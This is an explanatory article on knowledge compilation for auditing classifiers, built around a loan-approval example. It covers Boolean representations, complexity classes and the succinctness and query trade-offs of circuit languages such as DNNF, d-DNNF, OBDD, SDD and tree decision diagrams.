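# Knowledge compilation and AI auditing: which questions about a learned model can be answered efficiently

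## Background: classifiers as Boolean functions and audits as queries

Knowledge compilation is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to translate logical descriptions into forms that are easier to compute with. A researcher takes a description of a system, such as the wiring of a device whose faults a technician must diagnose, and translates it once, which may take a lot of computation. A computer can then use the translated version to answer certain kinds of questions quickly, as many times as needed. Generally, the more kinds of questions a form makes easy, the larger the translated description may have to be.

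Since the early 2000s, researchers have applied knowledge compilation to classifiers, which are learned models that sort inputs into categories such as approve or decline. This makes it useful for auditing. An auditor of a lending model may want to know whether it could ever approve someone with a given record, or whether belonging to a particular group ever changes the decision. These questions cover every possible applicant, including those nobody has tested, and whether a computer can answer them in reasonable time depends largely on how the model is represented.

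### From a trained model to a Boolean function

A credit model may contain millions of numerical parameters, but it returns only a decision for each application. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) starts from this observation. One of its examples is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, whose three yes/no features are the results of a blood test, a urine test and a scan. The classifier computes the probability that a patient is pregnant from these results and returns "yes" if the probability passes a threshold. The three results can combine in only eight ways, so one can list the answer for each combination and then classify patients without computing probabilities. The list defines a Boolean function that returns "yes" whenever the scan is positive or the blood and urine tests are both positive.

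In general, take a classifier with $n$ features, each of which is either true (1) or false (0), and code its two decisions as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The classifier is then a Boolean function, $f:\{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, define a model in exactly these terms, as is common in formal work on explaining classifiers. An input on which $f$ gives 1 is a satisfying input. (Logicians call it a "model", which invites confusion with the trained kind.)

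Boolean formulas can also represent classifiers with more than two classes. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives each class its own formula, so that every input satisfies exactly one of them. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) presents a faster way to produce such formulas for Bayesian network classifiers.

Numerical features such as age or body mass index must first be divided into intervals. Darwiche discusses a decision tree that compares age only with 18 and 40, and body mass index only with 25, 27 and 30. Two people aged 42 and 67 with the same body mass index must get the same decision, because no comparison in the tree distinguishes them. Three age intervals and four body mass index intervals therefore represent the tree exactly, with twelve combinations instead of infinitely many. The same method works for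 random forests, which take a majority vote over many decision trees, although some forests split a feature into thousands of intervals. It does not work in general for neural networks on continuous inputs. The boundary between their decisions can run diagonally through the feature space, so rounding the inputs means auditing a slightly different classifier.

A common way to turn intervals into Boolean features is to give each interval its own yes/no feature. This allows impossible combinations, such as an applicant who is both under 18 and over 40. An audit has to exclude these combinations with an extra rule, or it will report violations that no applicant could produce.

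Take, as a small example, a loan classifier with four features. I is true if the applicant's income is above a set level, D if the applicant has defaulted on a loan in the past, E if the applicant has a job, and G if the applicant belongs to a certain group, which a law against discrimination might protect. The classifier approves according to

f = (not-D and I) or (D and E and G).

An applicant with a clean record needs only the income. One with a past default needs a job and also membership of the group. No bank would write down such a policy, but a learning algorithm could pick it up from past decisions. Four features give 16 possible inputs, and six of them are satisfying inputs:

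| I | D | E | G | Part of the formula that is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not-D and I |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not-D and I |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not-D and I |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not-D and I |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | D and E and G |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | D and E and G |

### What tests can establish

Sixteen inputs are few enough to try one by one, but thirty features give $2^{30}$ inputs, more than a billion. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, the number of possible inputs is $2^{256}$, which has 78 digits.

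Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that the classifier above never gives a loan to anyone without sufficient income. The classifier breaks this rule on only one of its sixteen inputs, the applicant with a past default, a job and membership of the group. Someone who tests the other fifteen will find no violation. In general, if a tester sees only outputs, finds no violation and leaves out even one input to which the rule applies, then two functions fit the results, one that obeys the rule and one that breaks it on the missing input. This is true however the tests are chosen.

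Random sampling gives a weaker kind of assurance. If a fraction $p$ of all inputs breaks the rule, then $k$ independent, uniformly random tests all miss the problem with probability $(1-p)^k$. Ten thousand clean tests therefore show, at 95% confidence, that $p is below about 0.03%$. With thirty features, that still allows some 320,000 offending inputs. Computer scientists who study what one can learn about a function from its outputs alone use definitions that allow both a small fraction of exceptions and a small chance of error. In *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (2026), for instance, an algorithm may discard all but a few blocks of features if the resulting function differs from the original on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, and even this holds only with high probability. Such a guarantee may be enough for an auditor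 who wants to estimate how often something happens, but it cannot establish that it never happens.

Two networks with almost the same test accuracy can also be very different functions. Darwiche describes an experiment in which Shi and colleagues trained the same neural network design twice, from different random starting points, to tell the digits 1 and 2 apart in 16-by-16 images. The two networks scored 98.18% and 96.93% on test images. They then translated both networks into circuits and computed, across all $2^{256}$ possible images, how many pixels must change before the decision changes. The average was 11.77 pixels for one network and 3.62 for the other. Nearly all of those images are noise, so the averages are a poor guide to performance on handwriting.

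### How hard a question can be

To learn more than tests can show, an auditor has to reason from the classifier's internal structure. Complexity theory is the study of how much computation such reasoning takes and how that amount grows with the size of the input, which in an audit is the description of the classifier.

A problem is in the class P, or solvable in polynomial time, if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that never exceeds a fixed power of the input size. Computing the decision for a single applicant takes polynomial time, since one pass through the formula suffices. Going through all possible applicants takes exponential time. With $n = 50$ features, $n^2$ is 2,500, while $2^n$, the number of possible applicants, is about a million billion.

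NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can an applicant without sufficient income ever get a loan?" is in NP because any such applicant who gets a loan is a proof, and running the classifier on that applicant checks it. Finding the applicant may be harder. The standard example of an NP problem is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some input makes a formula true. SAT is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

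For a question in coNP, a "no" answer always has a short proof. One example is whether a classifier declines everyone with a past default. A single approved applicant with a default proves that the answer is no, but a "yes" may have no proof shorter than ruling out exceptions among an enormous number of possible applicants. Most assurances that a regulator would want from a lender are of this type.

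The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as finding how many of all possible applicants get a loan. If we know the exact count, we also know whether it is above zero, so counting is at least as hard as SAT.

Other questions nest "there is" and "for all". For example, are there two entries on this application that would secure its approval whatever the other entries were? Answering this means finding the two entries and checking that every way of filling in the rest leads to approval. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that allow more and more of these alternations, with NP and coNP at the first level above P. Requests for explanations quickly reach higher levels. Arenas and colleagues examine FOIL, a logical language for asking questions about classifiers, and prove that for every level there is a fixed FOIL question that is hard for that level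 even when the classifier is a decision tree. Theorists expect the hierarchy to keep growing forever; if nothing new appeared above some level, it would "collapse" to that level. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that an algorithm with a subroutine for exact counts could solve every problem in the hierarchy in polynomial time.

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, so a statement that some audit question has no polynomial-time algorithm usually depends on assuming that P differs from NP, or that the hierarchy does not collapse. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog of Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, offers reasons to believe that P differs from NP. It notes that many people have looked for a fast SAT algorithm without finding one, but gives more weight to the fact that such an algorithm would make all of NP easy. An algebraic relative of the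 assumption, VP≠VNP, is now a theorem. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs of it on 23 November 2026. The theorem is that polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications cannot compute the permanent, a certain function of a matrix. Theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, which remains open.

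All of these notions concern the worst case. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every SAT instance, but the hard instances could still be common or rare. SAT solvers, programs that search for satisfying inputs, are often very efficient on formulas from practice but take exponential time on some of them. Random formulas also vary in difficulty. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* treats the worst case separately from random formulas near a "critical threshold", a particular ratio of clauses to variables. A random formula almost always has satisfying inputs well below that ratio and almost never has them well above it.

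An advance on the worst case need not help in practice either. According to the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT for ANDs of three-literal ORs, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c>0$. OpenAI refuted this in October 2026 with an algorithm that also counts satisfying inputs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial factor. That is less than exponential but much more than polynomial, and SAT is still NP-complete. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it performs an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

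### Circuits, and the properties that make them useful

The same function has many descriptions, and the difficulty of an audit question can depend on which one is used. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) covers nine questions, three that ask for explanations and six that verify properties. All nine are tractable for decision trees, but none is tractable for random forests or binarized neural networks.

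*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first published in 2002) provides the common framework for comparing descriptions. It starts with circuits of AND and OR gates over literals, where a literal is a feature or its negation. These circuits are in negation normal form (NNF), which means that "not" occurs only directly in front of a feature. The size of a circuit is its number of connections. Any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has an equivalent NNF circuit that is at most twice as large.

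One circuit for the loan classifier has an OR gate at the top, with two AND gates as its inputs. The left AND gate takes the literals not-D and I, and the right one takes D, E and G. The circuit has seven connections.

Two flat kinds of circuit are familiar from logic textbooks. An OR of literals is a clause, and an AND of clauses is in conjunctive normal form (CNF). An AND of literals is a term, and an OR of terms is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The loan formula is already in DNF, with two terms. An equivalent CNF is

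(D or I) and (not-D or E) and (not-D or G).

To check it, set D to false, which leaves only I, and then to true, which leaves E and G.

A circuit is *decomposable* if the inputs of every AND gate share no variables. The loan circuit is decomposable because its left AND gate combines a part about D with a part about I, and its right one combines parts about D, E and G. The CNF is not, because all three clauses contain D. In a decomposable circuit, one can satisfy each input of an AND gate separately and combine the results, without one input requiring D to be true and another requiring it to be false. Decomposable circuits of this kind are called DNNFs, and every DNF is one of them.

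A circuit is *deterministic* if no two inputs of any OR gate can be true together. The loan circuit is also deterministic, since one branch requires not-D and the other requires D. Adding a third term, (I and E and G), doesn't change the function, because the new term covers only applicants whom the classifier already approves. But the circuit is no longer deterministic, because an applicant with a clean record, sufficient income, a job and membership of the group makes two terms true at once. A circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic is a d-DNNF.

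*Smoothness*, a minor third property, requires all inputs of an OR gate to contain the same variables. The loan circuit is not smooth because E and G occur only on the right. Adding gates that are always true, such as (E or not-E), fixes this, and Darwiche and Marquis note that this can always be done in polynomial time without losing the other two properties.

Decision diagrams fit the same scheme. An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, is a graph with a root and leaves marked "yes" or "no". Each node between the root and the leaves, and the root itself, tests one feature. Every path follows the same order of features, and paths may merge. With the order D, I, E, G, the loan classifier needs four test nodes. The root tests D. If there is no default, I decides the outcome. If there is a default, the diagram tests E and then, for applicants with a job, G. If I comes first and D second,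 the smallest diagram has five nodes, because D needs a separate node for each value of I. The order can affect the size of the diagram far more for larger functions.

An OBDD node that tests a feature X represents the circuit (X and α) or (not-X and β), where α and β are the parts of the diagram reached when X is true and when X is false. The OR gate is deterministic because X and not-X cannot both be true. The AND gates are decomposable because no path tests a feature twice, so every OBDD represents a d-DNNF. A sentential decision diagram (SDD) generalises the OBDD by replacing the linear order with a binary tree over the features. Its nodes can branch on whole formulas, exactly one of which is true on any input, instead of on a single feature.

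*Conditioning*, the simplest and most useful operation on all these circuits, fixes one or more features by replacing each with true or false wherever it occurs and then simplifying. Conditioning the loan classifier on "no past default" leaves I. Conditioning it on "past default" makes the left branch false and leaves (E and G), and also fixing E to true leaves only G. Arenas and colleagues describe the same operation in terms of inputs. A partial instance gives values to some features and leaves the others undefined, and its completions are all the ways to fill in the undefined features. The conditioned circuit describes the classifier's behaviour on exactly those completions. It is never larger than the original and keeps all the properties above.

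### One translation, many questions

Knowledge compilation has two phases. In the off-line phase, a compiler turns the original description into a circuit with the desired properties. In the on-line phase, the user queries the circuit, and each query takes time polynomial in the circuit's size. Darwiche and Marquis explain that the aim is to do as much of the computation as possible in the first phase, so that all later queries can reuse it. Compilation does not make hard problems easy. It may take exponential time, and the circuit may be exponentially larger than the original description, in which case queries can still be slow even though they take time polynomial in the circuit's size.

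Compilation makes sense only when there are many questions to answer. Darwiche and Marquis therefore require a target language to allow a fast test of whether a circuit implies any given clause. A fast check for a satisfying input is not enough, because a user would run it only once, whereas there are very many clauses to ask about. Audits tend to involve many questions, since each finding prompts more about other groups or other combinations of features. A lender's policy department may prefer rules in CNF, but the compiled circuit only has to suit an algorithm and doesn't need to be readable.

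### Audit questions as queries

Darwiche and Marquis distinguish queries, which return information about a function, from transformations, which return a new representation. Conditioning a circuit, negating it, and combining it with a rule are all transformations. Many audit questions need both a query and a transformation. For example, to find out about refusals, an auditor can negate the classifier and then run the same queries on the result.

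| Audit question | Query | Example for the loan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Can this decision ever occur? | Consistency: is there at least one satisfying input? | Can someone with a past default and no job get a loan? |
| Does this rule always hold? | Entailment: does every satisfying input obey the rule? | Does everyone who gets a loan have a sufficient income or a job? |
| How often does it happen? | Model counting: how many satisfying inputs are there? | How many possible applicants inside the group get a loan, and how many outside it? |
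| Do two versions behave alike? | Equivalence: do both give the same answer on every input? | Does any decision change if the bank deletes "and G" from the formula? |

Entailment queries come in several forms. The rule in the table is a clause, (I or E), so testing whether it holds is *clausal entailment*. The *implicant query* runs in the opposite direction, from features to decision, and tests whether fixing certain features guarantees a "yes". If the rule is itself a large circuit, such as a bank's whole lending policy in compiled form, the auditor needs *sentential entailment*, which tests whether every input that satisfies one circuit also satisfies the other. This is a stronger requirement than testing equivalence, since two circuits are equivalent precisely when each entails the other.

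The approval rate depends on how common each input is among real applicants, who are not spread evenly over the sixteen combinations. Six of the sixteen inputs lead to a loan, but the approval rate can therefore differ from 37.5%. To compute the rate, one weights each input by the share of applicants who have it and adds up the weights of the satisfying inputs.

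## The trade-off between compact representations and answerable queries

To run these queries, an auditor must first choose a representation language for the compiled classifier. The choice determines which queries take polynomial time and how large the circuit may have to be. Darwiche and Marquis compared more than a dozen restricted forms of NNF circuits in both respects and called the result a knowledge compilation map. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) still describes it as the standard reference for placing a language in this trade-off.

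### Choosing a language

Darwiche and Marquis propose listing the queries and transformations that the application needs, finding the languages that support all of them in polynomial time, and using the most succinct of these. An auditor who only asks whether certain decisions can occur and whether certain short rules hold can use a DNNF. To compute approval rates as well, the auditor needs something like a d-DNNF, which may be much larger. Comparing two versions of the classifier may require an OBDD, which may be larger again. Because the choice of language depends on the questions, it helps to write them down before compiling the classifier.

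A language $L_1$ is at least as succinct as a language $L_2$, written $L_1 \le L_2$, if there is a polynomial $p$ such that every circuit $\alpha$ in $L_2$ has an equivalent circuit $\beta$ in $L_1$ with $|\beta| \le p(|\alpha|)$, where $|\alpha|$ is the size of $\alpha$. If $L_1 \le L_2$ but $L_2 \not\le L_1$, then $L_1$ is strictly more succinct, written $L_1 < L_2$. This ordering ignores polynomial differences in size. For example, making a d-DNNF smooth adds only polynomially many gates, so smooth d-DNNFs and d-DNNFs are equally succinct.

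The definition of succinctness requires only that a small equivalent exists, however long it takes to find. For example, an unsatisfiable CNF is equivalent to the constant "false", which is a DNNF of the smallest possible size, but establishing this equivalence requires showing that the CNF is unsatisfiable, which is a coNP-complete problem. A favourable succinctness result therefore does not guarantee fast compilation, but an unfavourable one rules it out, because no algorithm can write down an exponentially large circuit in polynomial time.

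### From the most compact language to the least

The main ranking in the map is

$$\text{DNNF} < \text{d-DNNF} < \text{FBDD} < \text{OBDD} < \text{OBDD with a fixed order} < \text{explicit list}.$$

Each step adds a restriction, which excludes some small circuits. A DNNF is decomposable, and a d-DNNF is also deterministic. In a free binary decision diagram (FBDD), every branching tests a single feature and no path tests a feature twice, but different paths may test the features in different orders. An OBDD uses the same order on all paths. Its builder can choose that order to suit the function, whereas in the language "OBDD with a fixed order", all diagrams use one order chosen in advance. An explicit list gives every satisfying input separately, like the six-row table for the loan classifier.

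A fixed order can make a diagram much larger. Suppose a classifier approves an application only if 30 yes/no entries on the form all match the entries in a register. A diagram that tests the first entry on the form, then the first entry in the register, then the second pair and so on needs only three nodes per pair, 90 in total. If the order puts all the form entries first, the diagram needs a separate node for each combination of the 30 answers before it reaches the register, so it has at least $2^{30}$ nodes, more than a billion.

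The explicit list can be even larger. If a classifier approves everyone who meets at least one of 50 conditions, an OBDD needs 50 test nodes regardless of the order in which it tests the conditions, but the list has $2^{50}-1$ entries, about a million billion.

The step from DNNF to d-DNNF in Darwiche and Marquis's ranking depends on the assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. The other steps are unconditional. Darwiche and Marquis also cite an earlier result that explains why no language can fully avoid the trade-off. If some language had both polynomial-size circuits for all propositional formulas and a polynomial-time test for clausal entailment, the hierarchy would collapse.

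### Which property makes which query easy

The map covers the six queries from the previous section and two more. *Validity* tests whether every input satisfies the circuit, and *enumeration* lists all the satisfying inputs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit and the length of the list. "No" in the table means no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP. Prime implicates are a special kind of CNF.

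| Language | Consistency | Validity | Clausal entailment | Implicant | Equivalence | Sentential entailment | Counting | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| DNF | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Prime implicates | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DNNF | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | yes | yes | open | no | yes | yes |
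| OBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OBDD, fixed order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Explicit list | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Decomposability makes consistency easy to check, because the inputs of each AND gate can be checked separately. Conditioning then reduces clausal entailment to a consistency check. To find out whether every approved applicant has a sufficient income or a job, we set both I and E to false in the loan circuit. Both branches become false, so no satisfying input remains and the rule holds. Enumeration works similarly. The algorithm fixes one feature at a time and keeps only partial inputs that can still lead to a "yes", so listing $m$ satisfying inputs over $n$ features takes a number of consistency tests proportional to $mn$.

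None of the other properties helps by itself. A circuit that is only deterministic, or only smooth, supports none of the eight queries unless P equals NP. This is because one can quickly turn any CNF into a decision diagram that may test the same feature many times, by building a small diagram for each clause and replacing the "yes" leaf of each diagram with the root of the next. The combined diagram is deterministic, so a fast consistency test for deterministic circuits would solve SAT quickly.

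Adding determinism to decomposability makes counting easy, since no input satisfies more than one branch of the same OR gate and the algorithm can add the branches' counts. The count also determines validity, because a function of $n$ features is valid if it has $2^n$ satisfying inputs. The algorithm can then check whether a set of feature values is an implicant by conditioning the circuit on those values and testing whether the result is valid. If an applicant has no past default and a sufficient income, the loan circuit reduces to "true", so these two facts guarantee the loan.

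Restricting d-DNNF further, to FBDD, makes some circuits exponentially larger and isn't known to make any more queries efficient to answer. The only gain listed in the map is that circuits become easy to negate, by swapping the "yes" and "no" leaves.

Two OBDDs are easy to compare when they share a variable order. Each function has exactly one smallest OBDD for a given order, so one can reduce both diagrams to their smallest forms and check whether they are the same. When the orders differ, equivalence is still easy to check, but sentential entailment is not, because deciding whether two such OBDDs share a satisfying input is NP-complete. A bank that wants to test its classifier against its lending policy should therefore compile both with the same order.

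The explicit list supports no further queries, despite its size. It is also a very restricted kind of smooth d-DNNF. Darwiche and Marquis point out that dropping the extra restrictions moves the language several levels up the ranking and loses only sentential entailment and possibly equivalence.

### Languages outside the ranking

More restrictions on a representation do not always make more queries efficiently answerable. Every DNF is a DNNF, and the table's rows for the two are identical, but DNFs can be exponentially larger. For example, a DNF needs $2^{n-1}$ terms to represent "an odd number of these $n$ features are true", because changing any one feature changes the answer, so every term must mention all $n$. An OBDD for the same function grows only linearly with $n$.

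CNF supports only validity and the implicant query, neither of which DNF supports. To check whether certain features guarantee approval, one tests whether they make every clause of the CNF true. A DNF suits the opposite question, what all approved applicants have in common, because one can check its terms one by one. Some functions are much more compact as a CNF, and others as a DNF. For instance, an AND of $n$ two-literal clauses on separate features takes $2^n$ terms as a DNF.

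Prime implicates are harder to place. A *prime implicate* of a function is a clause that the function entails and that ceases to hold if one removes any literal. The prime implicates language consists of CNFs that list all the prime implicates of the function and no other clauses. For the loan classifier there are five:

(D or I) and (not-D or E) and (not-D or G) and (I or E) and (I or G).

The first three clauses are the CNF from the previous section. The last two follow from it, so a CNF doesn't need them, but listing them makes it possible to check entailment by lookup. A rule holds if it contains every literal of some listed clause. For example, the rule that every approved applicant has a sufficient income or a job is (I or E), which is on the list. Two functions are equivalent if their lists are the same, and one function entails another if it entails every clause on the other's list.

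Counting remains hard, though. A CNF whose clauses all have two literals and no negations, such as (A or B) and (B or C), is already a complete list of its prime implicates, but counting the satisfying inputs of such CNFs is #P-complete. An auditor with a list of prime implicates could therefore verify any rule about a lender's decisions and still be unable to compute the approval rate.

The lists can also be very long. Suppose a bank's policy requires at least one of ten kinds of collateral, and each kind requires nine documents of its own. The policy takes 91 clauses to write but has $10^{10}+90$ prime implicates. The 90 are the individual document requirements, and the $10^{10}$ are the clauses formed by choosing, for each kind of collateral, either the kind itself or one of its nine documents.

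Darwiche and Marquis did not know whether DNNF was at least as succinct as prime implicates. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2014) proved that it is not, using CNFs of the type just described, with one clause for each connection in a sparse but well-connected network. The smallest DNNFs equivalent to these CNFs grow exponentially with the number of features. Other functions have small DNNFs and exponentially many prime implicates, so which language is smaller depends on the classifier. The paper also proved unconditionally that some CNFs have no small DNNF. The map had derived this from the assumption about the hierarchy.

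### Transformations

Besides conditioning, negating a circuit and joining circuits with AND or OR, the map's transformations include *forgetting*. Forgetting a feature gives the function that returns "yes" whenever at least one value of that feature leads to a "yes". If the auditor forgets G, the loan classifier becomes

(not-D and I) or (D and E),

which describes the applicants who could get a loan if they had the right group status.

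All the languages support conditioning, but they differ widely on everything else. Some of the "no" entries in the table below hold unconditionally, and others hold if P differs from NP.

| Language | Negation | AND of two | AND of any number | OR of two | OR of any number | Forgetting one feature | Forgetting any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
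| DNF | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prime implicates | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DNNF | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| d-DNNF | left open | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| OBDD | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| OBDD, fixed order | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Explicit list | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Here DNF has an advantage over DNNF, since one can combine two DNFs with AND by pairing each term of one with each term of the other. The d-DNNF row is the weakest, although d-DNNFs support most of the queries. Determinism is easy to lose. For example, forgetting D in the loan circuit leaves I or (E and G), and an applicant who has a sufficient income, has a job and belongs to the group makes both parts true. One can repair a circuit this small by hand, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method works for all circuits.

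Only CNF has a "yes" in the column for "AND of any number", and it is not a suitable target for compilation because it lacks clausal entailment. For most of the target languages, joining any number of circuits with AND in polynomial time would make it possible to solve SAT in polynomial time. A single clause is easy to write in any target language except the explicit list, so one could compile any CNF by joining its clauses and then test the result for consistency. The explicit list fails because the combined list can be far longer than the lists being joined. For example, twenty rules of the form (A or B), each about its own pair of features, have three satisfying inputs each but $3^{20}$ together, about 3.5 billion.

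One can conjoin two OBDDs that share a variable order, and the result is at most about as large as the product of their sizes. This bound multiplies with each further diagram, so ten diagrams of size 100 could in the worst case produce one of size $100^{10}$. For general DNNFs, even a single conjunction can't be done in polynomial time unless P = NP, because two OBDDs with different orders are both DNNFs, and deciding whether they have a satisfying input in common is NP-complete.

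Short rules are an exception. Suppose an audit must exclude applicants who are both under 18 and over 40. The rule is a clause with two literals, and it splits into two mutually exclusive cases: the applicant is not under 18, or is under 18 and not over 40. One can condition a d-DNNF on each case and join the results with a deterministic OR gate, a technique Darwiche and Marquis use in one of their proofs. This at most roughly doubles the circuit's size. Ten such rules could make it about a thousand times larger, so it is safer to include them before compilation.

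Transformations also make some queries answerable. A classifier entails a policy exactly when conjoining the classifier with the policy's negation gives an inconsistent formula. Any language that supports negation, conjunction of two formulas and consistency checking therefore supports sentential entailment. OBDDs with a fixed variable order support it for this reason.

A language that lacks efficient negation may still be usable if one compiles the approvals and the refusals separately. With a DNNF for the refusals, an auditor can fix certain features and check whether any refusal remains. If none does, those features guarantee approval. But the DNNF for the refusals may be far larger than the one for the approvals. Bova and colleagues constructed CNFs whose DNNFs are all exponentially large, although the negations of these CNFs are short DNFs and hence small DNNFs.

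### Sentential decision diagrams

The map left a wide gap between compact DNNFs and the more convenient OBDDs. Darwiche introduced SDDs in 2011 to fill it. An SDD follows a *variable tree*, or vtree, a binary tree with one feature at each leaf. Each node of the tree divides the features below it into two groups, $X$ and $Y$, and the diagram branches according to

$$(P_1(X) \wedge S_1(Y)) \vee \dots \vee (P_m(X) \wedge S_m(Y)).$$

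Exactly one of the conditions $P_1,\dots,P_m$ is true on any input. In an OBDD, the conditions are always "this feature is true" and "this feature is false". For the loan classifier, letting $X$ contain D and I and $Y$ contain E and G gives three cases. An applicant with no default and a sufficient income gets the loan, an applicant with no default and an insufficient income is refused, and an applicant with a default gets the loan if E and G are both true.

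SDDs support the same queries and transformations as OBDDs if all the diagrams use the same variable tree. SDDs were often smaller in practice, but for several years nobody knew whether the difference could be exponential. Bova (2016), in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, proved that it could, using the *hidden weighted bit* function. This function counts how many of its $n$ features are true and returns the value of the feature with that number. If only features 2 and 4 are true, the count is two, so the function returns the value of feature 2, which is true.

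The function is hard for an OBDD because the count is unknown until the end, and any of the earlier features may turn out to be the one that matters. The diagram must distinguish too many combinations of their values, so its size grows exponentially for every feature order. An SDD can split the function into cases based on the count, such as "exactly three features are true, and feature 3 is among them". Each of the $2n$ cases has an OBDD of size proportional to $n^2$ in any order, so the whole SDD has size proportional to $n^3$. Bova used a modified function to prove the same kind of gap for *compressed* SDDs, which have a unique form for each function and variable tree.

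According to *On the Relative Succinctness of Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2018), SDDs can also represent, with only a polynomial increase in size, every function that has a small decision diagram that reads the features in the same order a constant number $k$ of times. But some functions with small SDDs need exponentially large diagrams of this type.

The unique form of an OBDD is also the smallest for the chosen variable order. The unique form of an SDD, however, can be exponentially larger than an equivalent SDD with the same variable tree, and joining two SDDs in this form can produce an exponentially larger one. SDDs in this form support only one of the map's eight transformations, negation, in polynomial time.

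A *structured d-DNNF* is a d-DNNF whose AND gates all divide the features as the variable tree does. It requires only ordinary determinism, so the conditions may overlap or leave some cases uncovered, as long as no input makes two whole branches true at once. Two such circuits with the same tree are easy to join with AND. This makes sentential entailment easy to check too, because one circuit entails another if joining them leaves the first circuit's count unchanged. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) showed that structured d-DNNFs do not support negation, which researchers had been asking about since 2008, in polynomial time. Nor do they support OR or the forgetting of a single feature in polynomial time. Some functions have a structured d-DNNF of size $n$ while every structured DNNF for their negation has size at least $n$ to a power that grows roughly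 like $\log n$. Since SDDs are easy to negate, these functions cannot have small SDDs, so structured d-DNNF is strictly more succinct than SDD.

### Tree decision diagrams and other recent languages

*A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduced tree decision diagrams (TDDs), which combine a variable tree with the well-behaved unique forms of OBDDs. A TDD works upwards from the leaves of the variable tree. At each node, it sorts the possible combinations of values for the features below it into groups, and each pair of groups from the two branches leads to at most one group at the next level up.

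With the tree used above, the loan classifier needs two groups for D and I: applicants with a default, and applicants without one who have a sufficient income. Applicants with neither a default nor a sufficient income need no group because they are always rejected. The classifier also needs two groups for E and G: applicants for whom both are true, and everyone else. It approves applicants in three of the four pairs of groups and rejects those with a default for whom E and G are not both true.

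In the smallest TDD, two sets of entries belong to the same group exactly when every way of filling in the remaining features gives the same output for both. The function and the tree therefore determine the number of groups, and Capelli and colleagues give a polynomial-time procedure that reduces any TDD to this smallest form. TDDs also support the same transformations as OBDDs. A computer can check in polynomial time that a diagram obeys the rules for TDDs, while checking that an OR gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete. This difference could matter to an auditor who receives a finished circuit from a lender.

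TDDs are more succinct than OBDDs but less succinct than SDDs. Some CNFs have TDDs of polynomial size while every OBDD has size at least $n^{c\log n}$ for some constant $c$. This growth is *quasipolynomial*, faster than any polynomial but slower than exponential. With $n = 1{,}024$ and logarithms to base 2, $n^2$ is about a million, $n^{\log n}$ is about $10^{30}$, and $2^n$ has 309 digits. The hidden weighted bit function requires exponentially large TDDs and OBDDs. Capelli and colleagues convert any TDD into an SDD whose size is at most about the square of the TDD's, though the SDD may need a different variable tree.

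They left open whether the gap between TDDs and OBDDs could be exponential. Within months, Berkholz and Micun (2026) showed in *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* that it is at most quasipolynomial. Any TDD for $n$ features has an equivalent OBDD of size at most proportional to $(\sqrt{n}\,w)^{\log n+2}$, where $w$ is the largest number of groups at any point in the tree. They also showed that two TDDs can be tested for equivalence in polynomial time even when their variable trees differ, which nobody has shown for two SDDs. It is still unknown whether any language with a variable tree can both have unique smallest forms and be exponentially more succinct than OBDDs. Berkholz and Micun also report that a program based on TDDs did well at the 2026 Model Counting Competition for a solver that compiles each constraint separately and then joins the results.

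Illner and Kučera added *weak* DNNFs to the map. In a weak DNNF, the inputs of an AND gate may share a feature unless one input contains the feature and another contains its negation. Weak DNNFs support the same queries and transformations as DNNFs and are strictly more succinct, so by the map's criterion they are the better choice for an auditor who needs only the operations that DNNFs support. Illner and Kučera have also written a compiler for weak DNNFs, called Bella.

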